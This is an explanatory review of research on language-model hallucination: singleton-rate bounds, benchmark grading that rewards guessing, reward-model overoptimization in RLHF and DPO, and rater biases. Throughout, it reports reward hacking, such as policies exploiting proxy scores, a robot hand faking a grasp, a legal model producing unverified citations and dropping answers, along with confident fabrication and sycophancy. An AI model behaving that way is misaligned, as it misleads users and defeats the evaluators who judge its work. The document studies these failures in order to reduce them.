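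$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of birthday examples in the training text are singletons, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The guarantee approaches that figure only for large $N$. With $\delta$ at zero, it is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

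The theorem doesn't depend on models forgetting facts they have seen once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) constructs a model that remembers every answer it has seen, including singletons, and guesses evenly among the possible answers to all other questions. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. It errs only on facts it has never seen, and the singleton rate indicates how common those are.

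The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. This suits birthdays better than nationalities, which a person's name may suggest. The singleton rate also can't explain every hallucination. Models are known for inventing references, for example, even though most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database does. They explain miscounted letters similarly. Models process text in chunks of several letters, and when asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

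### Imitating answers the model has no basis for

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model more likely to invent answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a model learns to do this when it imitates answers it has no basis for. Suppose a labeler knows an obscure writer's birthday and includes it in an example answer, but the model has never seen the date. Because the model has no knowledge of the date to retrieve, it can instead learn to answer birthday questions with a confident, specific date, and it may then make up dates for other people too.

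Writing "I don't know" as the example answer doesn't solve the problem, because if the model knows the date, the example would teach it to withhold what it knows. The right example depends on what the model knows, which the labeler can't see. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues that partly fits this account, in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination and later raised it.

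Schulman thought reinforcement learning could do better, because it scores answers that the model itself produces. A reward could set separate values for a right answer, a hedged answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. In an invented example, a plain right answer earns 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.5, an abstention 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a plain wrong answer −3. A model that maximizes this reward should abstain when its chance of being right is below 67%, hedge between 67% and 80%, and answer plainly above 80%. This works only if the model internally tracks how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that the internal activity of language models carries this information.

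### Right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, use a much cruder score. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability $c$ of being right, answering earns $c$ points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

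Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a made-up answer.

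An experiment with two small OpenAI models shows what this kind of grading rewards. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without instructions about scoring and then with an instruction to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
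| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini does slightly better, so its lower accuracy came from abstaining, not from knowing less. The instruction also makes GPT-5-mini answer about 62% more of the questions, but its share of right answers rises by only 6 points, so most of its abstentions had been well judged.

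The two models know about equally little but differ in what they do when they don't know an answer, so comparing them separates knowledge from incentives. More training text or a search tool can reduce the number of questions a model can't answer, while scoring affects how it responds to those it still can't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that some questions have no findable answer, so accuracy will never reach 100% however capable models become.

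Guessing under this kind of grading exploits a hackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. Suppose the proxy reward is accuracy and the true reward is accuracy minus a penalty for each wrong answer. Then o4-mini has a higher proxy reward than GPT-5-mini, but a lower true reward if the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points. The errors a model learns in pretraining don't exploit a proxy, because they come from fitting the training text, before any reward is involved.

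This half of the theory leaves a gap between benchmarks and training, because benchmarks usually measure a finished model, while preference training maximizes the score of a reward model. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. That is plausible, but their experiments don't measure how much hallucination this optimization causes. They also count preference training among the methods known to reduce hallucination, particularly for conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognize those as false, but are much less likely to notice that a stranger's birthday is wrong.

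### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is an old one from human examinations, where wrong answers sometimes cost points. Choose a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a chance $c$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$, so answering raises the average score only when confidence exceeds the threshold. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

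| Threshold $t$ | Penalty | 40% confident | 70% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −2.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 version gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.)

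Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the question, which they call an open rubric. The same model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and the ranking of models depends on an undisclosed threshold.

They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rubric, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer selecting for accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it raised every model's score at every penalty tested.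 But the result at a penalty of zero is for a different safeguard, because the researchers used a procedure there that picks the better of the two answers.

With a penalty of 1, telling models the penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it can't show what training on such scores would do.

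Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore learn to be careful when a prompt includes a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. Under their three categories, all errors also count as equally bad, although a wrong elevator capacity is more dangerous than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

### What the reward has to know

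A developer with an answer key can compute these penalties directly, as some systems trained to abstain do. A reward model trained on preferences has no answer key. Write $r_{\text{right}}$, $r_{\text{abstain}}$ and $r_{\text{wrong}}$ for the scores it gives to the three kinds of answer, with abstaining scored between the other two. Answering then pays if

$$c > \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

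The reward model has to identify wrong answers and score abstention correctly relative to both right and wrong ones. Pairwise comparisons are a poor way to learn the gaps between these scores, because the standard loss infers them from how often labelers prefer one response to another. Suppose labelers prefer a right answer to an abstention 73% of the time, which gives a gap of 1. A confidence threshold of 0.9 then requires a gap of 9 between an abstention and a wrong answer, so labelers would have to prefer the abstention in all but about 1 in 8,100 comparisons. The comparisons also don't record whether an error is annoying or dangerous.

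Errors that labelers miss weaken the penalty further. A reward model might give right answers 1 point, abstentions 0 and recognized errors −9, but score unrecognized errors as right answers. If it misses half of all errors, a wrong answer scores −4 on average, and the confidence above which guessing beats abstaining falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If it misses 90%, the average is 0, and guessing again never scores worse than abstaining.

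### Hallucination as a rational policy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model can keep hallucinating because it has learned a false picture of what earns reward. The paper treats hallucination as closely related to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In both cases, the feedback favors something other than truth, such as agreement or fluent, confident falsehood, and the model's picture of that feedback does not distinguish approval from accuracy.

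The framework comes from economics. A learner chooses actions and observes the feedback, but it can represent only a limited set of theories about how feedback works, none of them correct. It adopts the theory that best fits the feedback on its own actions and takes whichever action looks best under that theory. A behavior is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it produces feedback that leads the learner to continue it.

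A hypothetical example shows how such a trap can form. When a learner faces questions it can't answer, it can either make up an answer or admit that it doesn't know. Raters approve 60% of its made-up answers and would approve 80% of its admissions, but the learner wrongly assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If it always makes up answers, it gets 60% approval, estimates that admissions would get 40%, and keeps making up answers. It would do the same even if raters approved every admission, because it never tries one.

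The explanation needs the false belief only because honesty would earn more reward in this case. If a reward model scores fluent falsehoods above admissions of ignorance, a learner with accurate beliefs will also make up answers, and the simpler theory of a bad proxy reward is enough to explain this.

Several of the framework's assumptions fit preference training poorly. Xu and colleagues assume that the rules of feedback stay fixed, which is true while the reward model is frozen, but not when developers collect new comparisons and retrain it. They also assume that the learner forms beliefs about feedback and plans with them. PPO doesn't need such beliefs because it makes sampled answers more or less likely according to their scores. If the policy admitted ignorance even occasionally, the higher reward would make it do so more often, and it would escape the trap in the made-up case.

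They report that behavioral experiments on six model families match their predictions. Behavior alone can't show that the models hold false beliefs about reward, because a model that simply maximizes reward would also fabricate more when fabrication is rewarded.

Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape a model's internal assumptions instead of only adjusting rewards, because safe behavior appears abruptly at certain thresholds rather than growing steadily with the reward. In the hypothetical example, the threshold is 50%. Once fewer than half of fabrications win approval, the learner predicts that admitting ignorance will do better, switches to it, and finds that it wins approval 80% of the time. A penalty for wrong answers could therefore stop the fabrication where a bonus for honesty would fail, but only if the grader can recognize fabrications.

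## Laboratory experiments in which the true score is known

Researchers can't tell from the theory how soon training against a real reward model will stop improving a policy's answers. To find out, they have to track both the reward model's score and the actual quality of the answers during training. The score is easy to compute, but measuring quality means paying people to compare a great many answers. Most of these experiments therefore replace the people with a second model and treat its judgments as the truth.

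### Summaries that people came to dislike

In the best-known early experiment, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a reward model trained on human comparisons. They then trained a series of policies to optimize the reward model more and more strongly, and asked human labelers to judge the summaries.

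Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human ratings fell while the reward model kept predicting improvement, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The most heavily optimized summaries still conveyed the rough gist of a post, but in long, misspelled strings. The same profane demand to change some policy appeared in summaries of unrelated posts. The reward model had presumably seen very little text like this in training, so it had not learned to give it a low score.

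The experiment also gives a reason to use reward models anyway. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimize ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of their reward models.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole curve accurately, and how it changes with model size, requires far more judgments than researchers can afford to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its score as the true reward.

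The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies because these did barely better than chance. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0.

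In both methods the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance between the two. The curves that fitted the gold score are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that depend on the method and the reward model, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty coefficient of the same name. Roughly speaking, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the improvement bends downward.

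Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$. Substituting these values into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
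| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta)$ |

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the best-of-n peak score, but it is the position of the peak.) The best-of-n gain falls to zero at four times the KL distance of its peak, and the reinforcement learning gain does so at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the distance of its own peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

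For best-of-n, the KL distance follows from $n$ alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its density is 1. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. If no answers tie, the KL distance is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

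This comes to 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 nats for $n = 60{,}000$, so sampling 60 times as many answers adds only about 4 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it by running the experiment up to 60,000. The formula held, which makes it much more convincing than one chosen after seeing all the data.

Because the distance grows so slowly, best-of-n rarely goes far past the peak in gold score. With invented coefficients $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score peaks at $d = 3$, which is 9 nats or about 22,000 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 36 nats, or about $10^{16}$ samples for every prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the previous policy. Without a penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps,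 so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time.

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so equal KL distances don't mean equal amounts of optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning was less efficient at first and then reached a higher peak gold score.

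### What moved the peak

With larger reward models, overoptimization began later and was milder. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, small changes in it can shift the peak a lot. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and a larger proxy lowers $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 (again invented values), the peak moves from $d \approx 7.4$ to $d \approx 20$ and its height doubles from 1.5 to 3.0.

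More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes reduced it only to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues had expected larger proxies to need less data to clear the threshold, and other experiments inside OpenAI suggested that they do, so the finding that size made no difference to the threshold may be specific to this setup.

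A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, even though a more capable policy could plausibly be better at finding the proxy's mistakes. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warn that their curves may break down for models that can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs could not.

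The result for the KL penalty raises the most doubt about common practice. In this setup, a penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL distance but did not change the gold score at that distance. Its only effect on quality was to make training settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would have done. This is consistent with the benefits that Ouyang and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues saw from a penalty, because a run of fixed length needs something to keep the policy from going past the peak in quality. Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

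The researchers' explanation for the fall in the gold score matches the theory. Because independent bell-curve noise can't lower that score, they attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy's scores are inaccurate for answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may give higher scores to longer answers at any length, and the policy will then keep adding words past the point where they help. In other experiments with InstructGPT models, the researchers saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

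### The same hump in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO, which has no separate reward model, escapes the problem. They compared it on the Reddit summarization task with IPO and SLiC, which use the same log ratios but different losses. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected answer and penalizes overshooting it, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches the margin. They trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven settings of the penalty coefficient. Their measure of the true reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than a human-written one.

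All three methods produced the hump. When the penalty was weak, many runs did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest held up better and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results well, with half the error of a parabola in KL distance. A parabola in $d$, the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data confirm the hump but not its exact shape.

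The reason is that DPO's loss compares the probabilities of two answers and ignores every other answer to the prompt. Suppose a policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. If these fall to 4% and 1%, their ratio and the loss are unchanged, but 45% of the total probability has moved to answers that no rater has seen. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that under all three methods, the probability of both answers fell and some sequences outside the data gained a substantial share. Real language models generalize across similar answers, so the probability may well move to harmless answers, but the loss doesn't ensure this.

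A developer also cannot easily spot the turning point from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy's implicit reward ranked preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both.

### Ensembles, length and retraining

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a setup like that of Gao and colleagues but with a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate human inconsistency. They scored each answer by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. For best-of-n, this almost eliminated overoptimization and improved final performance by up to 70%. For reinforcement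 learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it in their experiments.

An ensemble can only catch errors that its members don't share. In the earlier three-answer example, a confident fabrication competes with an honest answer that scores 0.6. If three reward models score the fabrication 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and the ensemble uses the lowest score, the honest answer wins. If they score it 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, the fabrication still wins. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found the second situation in practice. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in their final tuning, and both beat single reward models. But some forms of reward hacking survived in both kinds of ensemble because every member made similar mistakes. This is worrying for hallucination, since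 reward models trained on the same labelers' judgments will tend to miss the same false dates.

Another approach is to remove a known flaw directly. *ODIN*, a 2024 paper by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, trains a reward model with two outputs, one that tracks the length of the answer and one that is pushed to be uncorrelated with it, and uses only the second as the reward. This removed nearly all of the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies improved. But length is only the easiest to measure of the many features a policy can exploit, and correcting for it may not stop overoptimization in general. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO, the hump in the performance curve remained and may even have become worse. The corrected model won more often once length was taken into account, but it did worse than the ordinary one at small KL distances.

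The third remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model, so that it never has to judge text very unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts for this. Divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages with a fresh reward model for each, and assume that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances add up. Each stage then contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

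$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The benefit is $\beta d\log k$, so at a fixed distance, going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. If training instead continues to the new peak, the formula predicts a peak $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. This growth can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

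Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), again with a simulated judge. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the judge's preferences, and the gains also shrank. Policies that continued from a previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, a lasting effect that the formula does not account for. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust, but it limited how far optimization could go.

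### A score for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question, using a proxy reward that did not measure correctness. During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, the rate expected from guessing, to 7.2%.

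The researchers wrote this proxy as a formula rather than training it on human preferences. It counts citations, legal jargon and words. Each count is measured relative to the starting model's answers, limited to three standard deviations either way, and weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. The score does not depend on whether the answer is right, or on whether there is an answer at all.

The entire drop in accuracy came from responses that left out the required answer line. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and a response without that line counted as wrong. The share of responses that included it fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among the roughly 35 responses that still had the line, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training. But on a smaller test set of 84 questions, the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one right answer out of five. It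 is therefore unclear whether the model's legal reasoning improved, worsened or stayed the same.

Sahoo and Shenk call the behavior strategic abstention and prove that a policy that never answers is optimal for their proxy. The proof assumes that adding the answer line doesn't affect the score, so a policy that never answers only ties with one that answers at the same length and in the same style. In fact, the line adds two words, and the formula rewards length up to about 308 words, so a model with room to spare would score slightly higher by answering. But the experiment cut every response off at 256 tokens (word pieces), which is too few for 308 words, and by the end of training most responses filled that limit. The simplest explanation is that the model wrote until it was cut off, before it got to the answer. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and note that testing the trained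 model with a higher limit would settle it.

The result still matters for hallucination because citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per response on the larger test set. In the smaller set, the researchers found 12 case names after training, all of which passed an automatic check of their form. One of them, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Some of the others may be shortened names of real cases, such as *Shoe v. Washington* for *International Shoe v. Washington*. No one looked them up in a legal database, so the experiment doesn't establish how many the model invented. It does show that a reward for citing cases produces more citations whether or not the cases exist.

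This experiment did not show the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. Accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. By the covariance formula, early improvement requires a proxy that starts out positively correlated with quality. Here, a second score built from the same three features was slightly negatively correlated with correctness before training. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking also requires a positive correlation at the start, so this case may not meet it.

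Sahoo and Shenk propose putting the answer first, capping the reward for length, counting only citations that exist in a database, and adding a reward for correct answers. They estimate that the reward for correct answers needs a weight of at least 2, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the proxy and a typical response late in training scores about 1.0. They haven't yet trained a model with any of these changes. The experiment used one model, one random seed and one set of weights.

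### Where a simulated judge differs from people

A gold reward model is perfectly consistent, whereas human labelers often disagree with one another, so Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from cleaner data than real ones do. The proxies were also the same kind of network as the gold model, trained from the same family of GPT-3 models, so they may share some of its errors. When both models overrate an answer in the same way, the experiment records an improvement.

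In one example of this difficulty from their paper, a small proxy with 12 million parameters picked the best of $n$ answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| $n$ | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
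| 3,000 | A bore hole, drilled to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, which lets in water and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranks a tornado above the right answer, a sponge, and the gold score falls, as it should. But the gold model also ranks the pothole above the sponge, so by the experiment's standard, going from 10 samples to 30,000 improved this answer. Results on single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions, but averaging doesn't remove consistent errors in the gold model.

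Such mistakes could be common for made-up facts. If labelers rarely notice a wrong birthday, a gold model trained on their choices will rarely penalize one either, and a policy that invents birthdays more and more fluently could raise both its proxy and gold scores. The measured gold score would then peak later than real quality, or not fall at all. The ratings in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* avoid this problem only in part. They came from people rather than a gold model, but those people judged summaries, where a careful reader can check every claim against the original post.

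Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they measured only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They give the example of an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A gold reward model trained on those people's choices would have scored the trick as a success.

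## Studies of what human raters and reward models prefer

When a claim is harder to check than to read, people rating text face the same difficulty as the people who watched the robot hand. Researchers have measured how often raters miss falsehoods by comparing their verdicts with more careful checks. They have also tested what reward models learn from such verdicts by having the models score pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

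### Factual errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. Harmful or offensive text appeared in fewer than 1% of the outputs, so the experiment can't show how raters treat toxicity.

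Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them or because they didn't notice them. A second experiment suggests they didn't notice them. The researchers told the models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the raters. They then checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

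| Style of answer | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers considered the assertive answers the most accurate and the cautious ones the least accurate, the reverse of what the researchers found. The researchers' ordering is uncertain because the 300 answers were spread over five styles (two others varied the complexity of the language), leaving only about 60 per style. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But for ordinary and assertive answers, the gap between the two columns is too large to attribute to the small sample.

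The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, which is less than three minutes' work at the study's median pay of just over £13 an hour. First impressions probably influenced them too. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as less factual, although being irrelevant to the prompt does not make an answer false.

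### How a confident fabrication wins a comparison

A rater doesn't have to like falsehood for a fabrication to win. In an invented example, a rater compares an assured fabrication with an honest answer that admits some doubt. If the rater notices the error, the honest answer wins. Otherwise the rater judges by style and picks the assured answer 80% of the time. If $p$ is the chance of noticing the error, the fabrication wins with probability

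$$0.8\,(1-p)$$

Raters prefer the fabrication more than half the time whenever $p$ is below 37.5%. At $p = 20\%$, they prefer it in 64% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits these choices will score it $\log(0.64/0.36)$, or about 0.58 points, above the honest answer. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, exponential tilting multiplies the odds of the fabrication relative to the honest answer by about 300. At $p = 60\%$, raters prefer the fabrication in only 32% of comparisons, it scores 0.75 points lower than the honest answer, and its odds fall by a factor of about 1,900. Better checking can therefore reverse the effect of training, even if raters' taste in style stays the same.

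An answer of "I don't know" may be rated even lower than a hedged one, since refusals were associated with the largest drop in ratings in the regression by Hosking and colleagues. If so, preference data can favor guessing for much the same reason that right-or-wrong benchmarks do.

### Stated confidence and calibration

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined existing datasets of human preferences and found that raters were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. When they asked language models to state how confident they were, on average 47% of the confident answers were wrong.

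Reward models can learn a similar bias. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models favored high stated confidence regardless of the answer's quality. A policy can therefore earn more reward by claiming more confidence, without learning any new facts.

Two corrections to preference training reduced calibration error across six datasets in two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, while performance stayed close to that of ordinary PPO. The first adds examples with stated confidence to the reward model's training data, so that it learns to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during PPO. It compares each answer's reward with a running average of past rewards, then raises the score of a confident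 answer if its reward is above the average and lowers it if below. Both methods use the preference signal to decide which answers deserve confidence, so if raters preferred a fabrication, the model would learn to be confident about it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. It measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to answers, rather than the confidence it stated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Post-training included more than preference training, so the result can't isolate the cause, and OpenAI has long since replaced the model.

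Even an unbiased reward model could have this effect. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right in 70% of such cases. If the reward model scores A just 0.2 points higher, tilting with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies A's odds by $e^2$ and raises its probability to about 95%, but A is still right only 70% of the time. Maximizing reward concentrates probability on the best-scoring answer, so the probabilities no longer match how often the model is right.

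Raters don't always favor confidence, however. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged about the pumpkin because they had told labelers to reward humility, though they didn't test this by training another model under different instructions. Their suspicion fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that scorers who could use any criteria they liked rated cautious answers lowest. Whether raters favor confidence or caution seems to depend on what developers ask them to value, and neither bias makes a model's confidence match its knowledge.

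### Length

Raters can judge an answer's length without checking any facts. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied how such a preference affects training in three settings with different preference datasets. Longer answers accounted for much of the gain in reward. When they replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, they reproduced most of ordinary preference training's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

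A score based on length doesn't reflect accuracy, so much of the measured improvement could have occurred without the answers becoming more accurate. Longer answers can be more useful, though, and the result doesn't show that a higher proportion of their claims were false.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for features that predict which answer people prefer in Anthropic's preference data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the effect remained after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

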